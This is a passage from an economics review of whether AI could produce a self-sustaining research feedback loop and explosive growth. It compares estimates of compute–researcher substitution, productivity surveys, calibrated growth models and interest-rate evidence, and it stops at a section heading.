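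Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily substitute computing for researchers, they should have responded by using far more computing per researcher.

The data consist of 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other employees. Pay figures came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Computing prices were based on rental rates for the chips that each company was probably using.

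They then fitted two models. In the first, research needs people and computing power. In the second, it needs people and experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Training runs have grown so much that these experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers, even though computing has become cheaper. The two models produced opposite results, and the table shows how each result changed with the data and method.

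| Data or method | Elasticity between researchers and computing | Elasticity between researchers and frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate the effect of pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's theory, an elasticity above one makes an explosion possible with a fixed supply of chips. If the elasticity is below one, an explosion would require ideas to get easier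 to find as technology advances, in which case human researchers alone could have set one off.

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, which is too generous to the first model. Under the different calculation of computing prices, that model's elasticity falls to 0.89, below the threshold of one in their theory. The standard error is about 0.10, so the true value could easily be slightly above or below one.

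The second model has a more basic problem. Companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of the computing used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also means they calculated the quantity to be explained partly from one of the explanatory variables, so the model's very close fit to the data is partly automatic.

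The one-third figure is doubtful. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two estimates may define research differently. An error of the same size in every year would not affect the first model's elasticity, but a gradual shift of computing towards experiments would.

The exact value of the elasticity matters even if it is below one. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an elasticity of about 0.83 means that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times faster with the same chips. Giving thinking and experiments equal weight reproduces that figure, and with the same weights an elasticity of 0.5 would allow the pace of progress only to double. Forethought quotes Epoch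 AI's judgement that no good estimate of the elasticity exists.

Better algorithms may also offer a way around the shortage. If one halves the computing needed to run both experiments and AI researchers, the same chips can run twice as many of each, and research effort doubles however poorly one can replace the other. But if new ideas have to be tested in runs that use as many chips as the latest models, a better algorithm lets each experiment test a more capable system without increasing the number of experiments.

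The supply of chips could also limit progress in algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates by Gundlach and colleagues that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, improved about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates compound to nearly a hundredfold for frontier models and less than eightfold for small ones. Some apparent progress in software may therefore depend on the growth in computing that accompanied it.

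Better evidence would require experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. The newest theoretical paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), deliberately leaves shortages of computing for training and experiments out of its model.

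### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues combine the available estimates into a test of whether AI progress is already accelerating by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Their condition multiplies three numbers, and the product has to exceed one:

- **The return to research.** They set this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled.
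- **The effect of better algorithms on capability.** Across past models, each 1% increase in training computing went with a gain of about 0.065 points on the index. They assume that a 1% improvement in algorithms has the same effect. Tripling efficiency then adds about seven points.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research effort, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.

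They therefore calculate how large the third number would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional point of capability has to raise research effort by about 15%. Research that is 15% more productive eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient, and those algorithms add another point. If each point adds only 9%, the first point leads to another 0.6 points, those lead to about 0.35, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 points including the first.

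The threshold is sensitive to the first number, the rate at which algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate, and the table shows what each would imply if research inputs still tripled every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
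| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of frontier models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, as used in the calibration | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

The fastest estimate, which Anson Ho published in February 2026, lowers the threshold to below 9%, and the same test would then suggest that progress is already accelerating by itself. Research inputs could also have grown faster than threefold a year. If they grew fivefold while algorithms improved threefold, the threshold would rise to about 23%.

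The 9% comes from a comparison over about a year and a half. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, together with its programming tool Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a more recent survey, Anthropic staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. The comparison is imprecise because the survey appears in the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

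Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also measures only what people get done, and people are just one input to research. In another study they cite, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a third of the weight in research, making it four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%. Spread over 16 points, that is about 3% per point, far below the threshold.

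An average over 16 points can also hide a recent surge. Suppose the first ten points made research 1.5 times as productive and the next six raised that to four times. The average is still 9%, but the last six points added about 18% each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

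Their paper also gives enough information to make a second estimate, which is much lower. In a simple model of research, the effect of one more point equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by how much extra computing one point of capability is worth. Older data suggest that a point is worth 15% to 30%. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers. If it spent 5%, one more point would raise research effort by about 1%. The companies don't publish this share, and the estimate of what a point is worth combines two studies of different tasks and older models. Still, the gap between 1% and the earlier estimate of 9% shows that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

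### What companies and outside researchers have measured

AI companies have the best data on their own research, but they also have commercial reasons to slant how they describe it. Their published evidence ranges from staff opinions to counts of code, and little of it measures research progress directly.

The fourfold figure is a self-assessment by Anthropic's staff. Technical workers reported smaller gains, between 1.4 and 2 times, in a survey METR published in May 2026. People can misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI. METR found in an experiment that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source programmers slower.

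Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This measures actual output, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. If writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, doing it eight times as fast makes the whole project only about one and a half times as fast.

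They also compared Claude with human researchers at deciding what to do in AI research. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This comparison bears more directly on whether human judgement will remain a bottleneck. Mythos Preview still made the worse decision more than a third of the time, and a few bad decisions about large experiments can waste more resources than many good decisions about small experiments save.

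Tests of AI research skills give mixed results. According to documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on problems such as making a program run faster. The same models often fail at complex debugging, where they have to find out why a system isn't working.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Chips used this way can't run experiments, so the company evidently thinks AI's work is worth the lost experiments. The starting share must have been 1% or less, but OpenAI did not report it, and a rise from 0.01% to 1% would have little effect on research as a whole. The growth also complicates the calibration, because it adds to research inputs. If progress speeds up after a company devotes much more computing to AI researchers,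 some of the speed-up comes from the added computing and not from more capable AI.

Another METR study, published in July 2026, compared the cost of progress made by AI agents and by people. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. This suggests that agents quickly use up the easy discoveries, and that running more of them for longer adds little.

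The study covers one task, and its results for agents come from a single run. A more capable model could find improvements that this one missed, but that gain would come from greater capability. The study is mainly evidence against an intelligence explosion driven only by adding more copies of the same AI.

### Why faster AI research may not speed up the economy

NanoGPT is an ideal problem for AI because each attempt produces a numerical result within minutes. A hospital that changes how it treats patients may need months to learn whether they are better off, and other hospitals may get different results. AI can therefore practise and improve much faster on tasks like NanoGPT than on tasks like improving patient care.

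In the model Cunningham and colleagues use, only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms are part of the feedback loop. Whether broad abilities also accelerate depends on how much each improvement in algorithms adds to them, and that amount can shrink. If algorithms start to improve twice as fast but each improvement adds only a quarter as much to AI's ability to do other work, that ability grows half as fast as before.

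A shortage of data is one reason to expect the search for better algorithms to be automated before many other jobs. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so ordinary progress might be enough to automate much of this search. Automating other jobs may require examples that companies have yet to collect, or feedback that only real use can provide. The programmer and writer Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. If so, an automated laboratory might still have to wait for data from the outside world.

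The calibration estimates how much research effort rises with a single index of capability, so it does not test for this difference. AI research could pass the 15% threshold through gains in programming and mathematics alone, even if AI improves little at most other paid work.

So far, the gains from AI look much larger in AI research than in the rest of the economy. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, Ivan Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year. Staff at an AI company who report a fourfold gain do a different kind of work and use tools made by their own colleagues.

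Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even a system built only to improve test scores might discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either discovery would help AI do jobs for which data is scarce, and would quickly turn a narrow acceleration into a broader one.

AI research also depends on the wider economy for money. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors still pay for much of their spending because they expect larger revenue later. While investors keep doing so, the companies can buy chips for research before AI is useful in most jobs. If customers outside software don't start buying AI, the feedback loop would have to continue with slower growth in the supply of chips. The disputed elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers would matter most then.

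## Growth forecasts from calibrated models

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of about 300. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts published since the release of ChatGPT, in which AI adds between 0.1 and 30 percentage points to annual growth over the next decade. The gap between the highest and lowest forecasts reaches nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, more than ten years of current world output.

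These forecasts use calibrated models, which are sets of equations whose constants come from data or earlier studies. Most of the low forecasts are sums of what firms would save by using AI for work they already do. The highest forecasts come from models in which AI takes over all work and the economy can build more AI.

### Adding up cost savings

The best-known low forecast comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which, for small changes, making an activity cheaper raises total productivity by the percentage saved multiplied by that activity's share of output. A 10% saving on work that makes up 5% of GDP therefore raises productivity by 0.5%.

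In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with different inputs and got a result almost ten times as high. The table shows both calculations as they present them.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays within ten years | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
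| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| TFP gain over ten years (the product) | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |

Acemoglu's first two inputs multiply to 4.6%, the share of output that AI affects within a decade. The other two multiply to a cost saving of about 15%. Multiplying the two products gives a gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year, which would raise growth from 2% to 2.07%. He then lowers the estimate because the experiments behind the 27% figure mostly covered easy, well-defined tasks, and he expects AI to save less on harder ones.

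The largest disagreement is over how many tasks AI could affect. The 19.9% comes from a 2023 study of whether language models could greatly reduce the time a task takes. The 60% comes from another 2023 study, of the abilities that jobs require. The second study did not measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the exposed work is not concentrated in a few industries.

The next input, 23%, is an estimate of the share of computer vision tasks that American firms could profitably automate at the computing prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that those prices never fall. Aghion and Bunel assume that the cost falls by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% after ten years. If the cost halved every year, the share would reach about 80%. Their correction seems right in principle, although computer vision may be a poor guide to language models.

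To estimate the savings, Acemoglu averaged a 14% gain among customer service workers and a 40% gain among professionals doing writing and analysis. Aghion and Bunel used a later, larger estimate of 25% for customer service and added a study in which programmers gained 56%. Acemoglu had left that study out because he considered its task too narrowly defined.

All three experiments date from 2023 or earlier, before companies sold agents that do long programming jobs on their own, so both estimates rest on capabilities that AI has since surpassed. Better AI would raise the first three inputs, but even if it affected every task, paid off in all of them and saved 40% of labour costs, TFP would rise by only 23% over the decade, or about 2 points a year. The formula counts a one-time saving on existing work, so no plausible set of inputs produces growth of tens of per cent a year.

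Acemoglu has not changed his forecast much. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in June 2026 that he still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over a decade, with AI profitably automating about 5% of tasks. GDP would rise by 1% to 1.5%, more than TFP, because higher productivity also attracts investment. Acemoglu said that huge gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can). He doubts such systems are near. His forecast is therefore compatible with explosive growth after AGI, and his dispute with those who predict such growth is largely about whether AGI is coming soon.

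The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* refines the method by adding likely adoption rates and accounting for links between industries, since cheaper output in one lowers costs in others. Its main estimates are 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic put data on how people use its Claude models into the same framework and got 0.7 to 1.8 points. Those data reflect newer AI, but they come from people who chose to use it, and the company has an interest in a high figure.

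Haskel and Corrado base their forecast on investment rather than tasks, assuming that recent trends in spending on software, data and other intangible assets continue. MS2Discovery, a research institute at Wilfrid Laurier University, reports their central estimate as up to 1 percentage point a year of labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

Aghion and Bunel made a second estimate by comparing AI with past technologies. When electricity spread through European industry in the 1920s, annual productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 3.1%. In the United States, it rose from 1.4% to 2.2% as computers and the internet spread after 1995. A similar wave from AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth if it matched the first, or 0.8 if it matched the second. Both earlier waves ended, and Aghion and Bunel expect this one to end too once every firm has adopted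 AI. Their comparison assumes that AI is not a larger change than these earlier technologies. It also leaves out AI's effect on research, which they think could raise growth permanently.

American productivity data may already offer some evidence on these forecasts. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review updated in March 2026, finds signs of gains from AI in newly revised national figures, but Stanford's tracker still rated productivity growth neutral in July. If growth rose by an extra percentage point a year for several years, that would be hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 points a year, which is too small to detect.

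### Scenarios with an end to human work

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask what happens if automation continues until no tasks remain for people. They divide work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs for each one. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises exponentially over time. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so the tasks left to people can limit total output. Machines do 61% of the tasks at the start, a figure chosen so that workers receive two thirds of income, as they actually do.

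In the business-as-usual scenario, there is no upper limit to the complexity of human tasks. Machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output grows by about 2% a year. In two other scenarios, human abilities have a limit, which machines reach after 20 years in one and 5 years in the other. Growth then settles at 18% a year in both. Korinek, who summarises the work in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), stresses that the scenarios differ only in how complexity is distributed across tasks.

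The 18% follows from a short calculation. In a fully automated economy, long-run growth is

(A − depreciation − impatience) / η

Korinek and Suh set A, which is what a machine produces in a year as a fraction of its cost, at 0.5. They set depreciation at 10% a year and impatience, the rate at which people discount the future, at 4%. They set η, which measures people's reluctance to consume less now in return for more later, at 2. Growth is then (0.50 − 0.10 − 0.04)/2 = 0.18, or 18% a year. It would be 5.5% if A were 0.25 and 43% if A were 1. Korinek and Suh describe their parameters as standard in the literature, but nobody has observed A for machines that can do all human work.

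Growth also takes off before machines can do every task, once they can do so many that machines become scarcer than people. Wages then fall to what a machine would earn. With the initial stock of capital, this happens when machines can do about 82% of tasks. In the five-year scenario, it happens after about three years.

Such a take-off can also be temporary. In a fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of work, but a long tail of tasks remains unautomated, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse as in the five-year scenario. After about nine years, the economy has built enough machines to make labour scarce again, and wages recover. A few years of very fast growth would therefore not prove that the economy had entered a Singularity.

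Korinek and Suh took their timing, a range of 5 to 20 years, from an estimate that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Their simulations show how an economy might behave if that estimate is right, but they are not evidence for it.

### Letting investment drive automation

In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the pace of automation depends on how much the world spends on AI. Its name is short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and users can change its assumptions on a website. Each simulated year has the same steps:

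- Spending on chips, chip research and AI software increases effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
- The size of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do.
- The computing power left for running AI determines how many digital workers do those tasks.
- Digital workers, people and ordinary capital produce output, part of which goes back into AI.

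The share of tasks that AI can automate rises with the logarithm of training compute. If full automation takes a million times as much training compute as AI needs to start taking over new tasks, each tenfold increase automates another sixth of the tasks that remained at the start. By default, the model assumes that large enough training runs will automate every task.

In GATE, the extra cost of investment rises with the square of how much a country or industry builds at once. If doubling the capital stock within a year costs twice the normal price per unit of capital, increasing it by 10% costs only a tenth more per unit.

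Growth in the default scenario is nevertheless enormous because investment in AI is so high. The podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singled out the scenario's figure of 23% growth in world output in 2027. When Epoch AI announced the model, it acknowledged that the default settings immediately devote about 20% of world output to AI, which it called unrealistic. In a later article, Epoch AI gave the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 as $25 trillion. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent $410 billion that year, about one sixtieth as much.

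GATE's assumptions make the $25 trillion less absurd. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which would go to the owners of AI after full automation. At a discount rate of 5%, one year of that income two decades from now is worth nearly $19 trillion today. But GATE has a single planner who invests on behalf of everyone and, by default, knows that full automation will come. Real investors don't know this, and competitors would take part of their profits. Epoch AI included optional settings for these two problems, both of which lower investment. One makes the planner unsure whether automation will stall, and the other reduces the perceived benefit of research.

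GATE leaves out other things that would slow growth, including shortages of training data, regulation, and the robots that digital workers would need to do physical jobs. It also leaves out general improvements in technology from AI, which would speed growth up. Growth in the model therefore comes from having more workers and tends to level off after full automation. Its authors think it may be too conservative about the eventual growth rate for this reason, even though its path for the 2020s is far too fast. After the release, Epoch AI considered explosive growth possible in a wider range of scenarios than before.

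### Weak links in the simulations of Jones and Tonetti

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti also allow machines to take over both production and research, but growth accelerates much more slowly in their 2026 simulations. It speeds up over the next 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The gain by 2060 averages about half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

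In "Past Automation and Future A.I.," Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti calibrate a growth model to American history. In the industries they studied, the productivity of machines grew at least 5 percentage points a year faster than that of people. Even so, the tasks still left to people act as weak links, limiting output however much the machines improve. Research has weak links too, so automating part of it does not set off explosive growth.

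By Korinek and Suh's numbers, machines that do 61% of tasks would raise output by only about 50%, even if their supply were unlimited, because the other 39% of tasks would still depend on a fixed number of people.

Past data constrain Jones and Tonetti's approach, which is its strength over a scenario built on Hinton's guess. But those data come from decades in which each machine did a few specific jobs. If a single AI system could learn most of the remaining tasks within a few years, the pace of past automation would be a poor guide. Jones and Tonetti's simulations are best read as a forecast of what happens if AI continues the past pattern of automation, even at a somewhat faster pace.

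### The assumption that matters most

The table compares the models by their main assumptions. GATE's entries are for its default settings.

| Model | Tasks AI can do, and when | Substitution between tasks | Research automated? | Investment | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 5% within ten years | Irrelevant for small changes | No | Rises slightly | Adds up to 0.07 points a year |
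| Aghion and Bunel | 30% within ten years | Irrelevant for small changes | No | Not modelled | Adds 0.68 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti | A slowly growing share | Below one | Gradually | Grows roughly with output | Output 4% higher by 2040 |
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | 1% of the remainder each year, never all | 0.5 | No | About a quarter of output | 2% a year in total |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI | All within 20 or 5 years | 0.5 | No | Rises to 56% of output | 18% a year in total |
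| *GATE* | All, once training runs are large enough | Below one | No, but spending improves chips and AI software | AI gets 20% of world output at once | 23% in 2027 |

Most of the gap between forecasts comes from whether machines eventually do all, or nearly all, tasks. Korinek and Suh's scenarios are close to a controlled test because they share the same elasticity of substitution, machine productivity and attitudes to saving. Changing only the path of automation raises long-run growth from 2% to 18%. This result requires neither automated research nor a high elasticity.

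Investment matters almost as much, but only after automation has gone far enough. In the AGI scenarios, people choose to invest 56% of output, as the table shows. If they kept investing 25%, the fully automated economy would grow by only 2.5% a year, because its machines produce half their cost each year and wear out at 10% a year. If the machines produced their full cost in a year, the same 25% would give growth of 15% a year.

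The reverse experiment, which raises investment without further automation, has a much smaller effect. If people invested 56% of output while machines still did 61% of tasks, output would rise by about a third and then stop growing. So investment cannot replace automation, but automation encourages investment by raising the return on capital. It is uncertain whether people would more than double the share of output they invest today, since those who expect to be much richer also have a reason to spend now.

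*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a simulation study by RAND, an American research organisation, isolates a similar difference by comparing a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, with an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. Annual growth is 3.8 percentage points higher in the Agent World on average, but the median difference is 2.6 points, so a minority of simulations with very fast growth raises the average. RAND's full report describes these results as an upper bound because they assume that companies deploy AI safely and successfully.

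The models in the table that reach double-digit growth do so by adding machines, which depends on AI that can do nearly everything. Partial automation could still be enough if returns to AI research were strong, as in the simulation by Davidson and colleagues.

### Diffusion and the firms that need not wait

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic effects of AI will take decades, however quickly the technology improves. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, individuals adopting them, and firms and institutions slowly reorganising around the technology. Benchmarks measure progress in methods, not the reorganisation that productivity mostly depends on.

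Their argument is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital cannot adopt a diagnostic system on test scores alone, because those scores may not hold for the hospital's own patients. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed about two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it. Regulators and insurers therefore ask for evidence from actual use. Collecting it takes time, and a more intelligent system may not be able to speed it up.

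Electricity is the standard precedent for a delay between a new technology and its productivity gains. Aghion and Bunel describe how factories first used electric power with the old layout, in which a single rotating shaft drove every machine. Productivity rose only when small motors let each machine stand wherever the work required, about thirty years after the technology was invented. When a similar lag would end for AI depends on the starting date. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and expect gains within a few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put them in the 2050s.

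Narayanan and Kapoor also cite survey data from 2024, when about 40% of American adults used generative AI but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures describe chatbots that needed a person to give each instruction, so they are weak evidence about agents that can work alone for hours. However, an agent also has to fit into an organisation before it is much use.

The main reply is that AI firms can compete with old firms instead of waiting for them to change. An accounting firm may take ten years to reorganise around AI, but a new firm with AI accountants could win its clients sooner. The new firm would have no old procedures to replace, and it could expand by renting more computers. The factories that first used electricity well were often new too.

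This route could be quick, but it would be almost invisible in GDP at first. Suppose AI-run firms produce 0.1% of output and double in size every year. In the fifth year, they add 1.6 percentage points to growth. By the end of the ninth, their output equals half of the original economy, and they add about 20 points to growth that year. If they grow by 30% a year instead, they need about 24 years to reach the same size. These figures assume all their output is additional. If half of their sales only replace those of older firms, the contribution to growth is about half as large.

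New firms cannot avoid every obstacle. The law may require a licensed auditor to sign the accounts, and a company that builds houses or runs clinics needs land, permits and its customers' trust. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that politics and regulation could substantially slow deployment even if AI progress became self-sustaining. The case for rapid entry is therefore strongest in software and business services, and weakest in health care, education and construction.

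The effect of such obstacles depends on whether they delay automation or prevent it. In Korinek and Suh's model, stretching the transition from 5 years to 20 postpones growth of 18% a year without reducing it, but permanently keeping some tasks for people caps output. Korinek and Suh consider jobs that society reserves for people even though machines could do them, such as those of judges and priests. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport and the oversight of AI as other areas where people may stay in demand. If such work made up 10% of all tasks, output in Korinek and Suh's calibration could still rise about 23-fold before the limited supply of labour stopped it, enough for 17 years of growth at 20%. If it made up 30%, output would stop rising before it tripled.

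## Interest rates, asset prices and expert surveys

The calibrated models produce different results mainly because they use different assumptions about how far automation will go. Investors have to make similar guesses, and they lose money when they guess wrong. If many of them expected a Singularity, they would already be saving and lending differently, and long-term interest rates would probably reflect this. Surveys measure informed people's expectations more directly, but respondents lose nothing if they are wrong.

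### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them a higher return. Economists summarise this in a formula for the real interest rate, the rate that remains after inflation:

r = ρ + θg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and ρ measures impatience, the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. θ measures how quickly the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If θ is 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar.

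Suppose ρ is 1% and θ is 1. Growth of 2% a year then implies a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 20% implies a rate of 21%. Someone who will be 20% richer next year values a dollar received then at about 83 cents today, and impatience lowers that by nearly a cent, so she will lend a dollar only if she gets back about $1.21. If θ is 2, the two rates rise to 5% and 41%.

Korinek and Suh's growth formula is the same equation solved for the growth rate, g. In their AGI scenarios, with growth of 18%, impatience of 4% and θ equal to 2, the real interest rate is 40%.

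Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. In the formula, a 1% annual risk of extinction has the same effect as an extra point of impatience, adding about one percentage point to the rate. High real rates could therefore indicate that investors expect transformative AI soon, but not whether they expect it to go well.

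Chow and colleagues also checked that growth and interest rates move together in practice. They used government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, because their yields (the annual return from holding them to maturity) are real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields on 10-, 15- and 20-year bonds tended to precede faster growth over the same number of years. The growth periods overlap heavily, however, and the American data run only from 1999 to 2022, so only four starting years have a full 20 years of growth after them.

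They found similar results with inflation forecasts from 89 countries. Several earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship, but most of them used shorter-term rates or cruder measures of expected inflation. None of this evidence comes from an economy growing at anything like 20% a year, so applying it to a Singularity is a long extrapolation.

### The conflict between Nordhaus and Trammell and Korinek

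Trammell and Korinek also conclude that rates would rise, but they start from production. If a machine can build A machines a year, nobody will lend for a return below A, so the interest rate has to equal the return on capital. As machines get better at building machines, A rises, and so does the interest rate. But in 2015 Nordhaus had written that interest rates fall to zero in a Singularity. None of the six supply-side indicators in his 2021 article is an interest rate.

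In his own model, the return on capital rises instead of falling to zero. If the economy saves 20% of output and capital initially receives a third of income, a dollar of capital earns about 11 cents a year at the start, before depreciation, and more than 20 cents after twenty years. A fall to zero would make sense if capital became abundant while labour stayed scarce, since each extra machine would then earn less than the last. But his simulation produces a Singularity only because machines can replace labour easily enough to prevent those diminishing returns.

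The rate on safe bonds could still fall. Trammell and Korinek treat lending money and owning machines as equally safe, but a government bond and a share in an AI company carry very different risks. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. Such an economy would fit Nordhaus's view of the interest on safe bonds and Trammell and Korinek's view of the return on capital.

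Maresca's result comes from differences between investors. AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds may own few shares and depend on wages that AI threatens. These savers expect to be poorer, so they save more, even though the economy is getting much richer. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth because it will have strategic value after AI arrives, and expectations of transformative AI push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. Whether such expectations raise or lower interest rates therefore depends on who gains from AI and why people save.

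### What low yields can rule out

In their January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

The simple theory also allows a third possibility, that investors saw a Singularity as possible but not likely. Suppose they see a 10% chance that, by the time a thirty-year bond pays out, people will be extinct or so rich that the payment is worth nothing to them. This lowers the bond's price today by at most 10%, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance adds at most 2.3 points, and a 90% chance at most 7.7.

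Changes in government borrowing or monetary policy can easily hide a difference of a third of a percentage point in yields. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors as a group did not confidently expect a Singularity within thirty years, but they can't show that investors put the chance below one in ten. If investors shared Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of even odds of explosive growth before 2100 but placed most of that probability after 2055, the effect on thirty-year bond yields would be hard to detect.

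One explanation from Chow and colleagues is that markets underestimate AI, which raises the question of why better-informed investors don't correct the price. They could bet on higher rates by borrowing long-term bonds and selling them. If the real yield on a thirty-year zero-coupon bond rose from 2% to 5%, its price would fall by 58%. But the bet pays off only once other investors change their minds, which might take fifteen years, and keeping it open costs money in the meantime. Also, most bond traders are paid to forecast inflation and central bank decisions over the next few months, not AI over the next few decades.

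By 2026, yields were a slightly stronger signal. In July, Stanford's team rated the ten-year real interest rate as mild evidence of an economic transformation. But in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

### Bond yields around AI model releases

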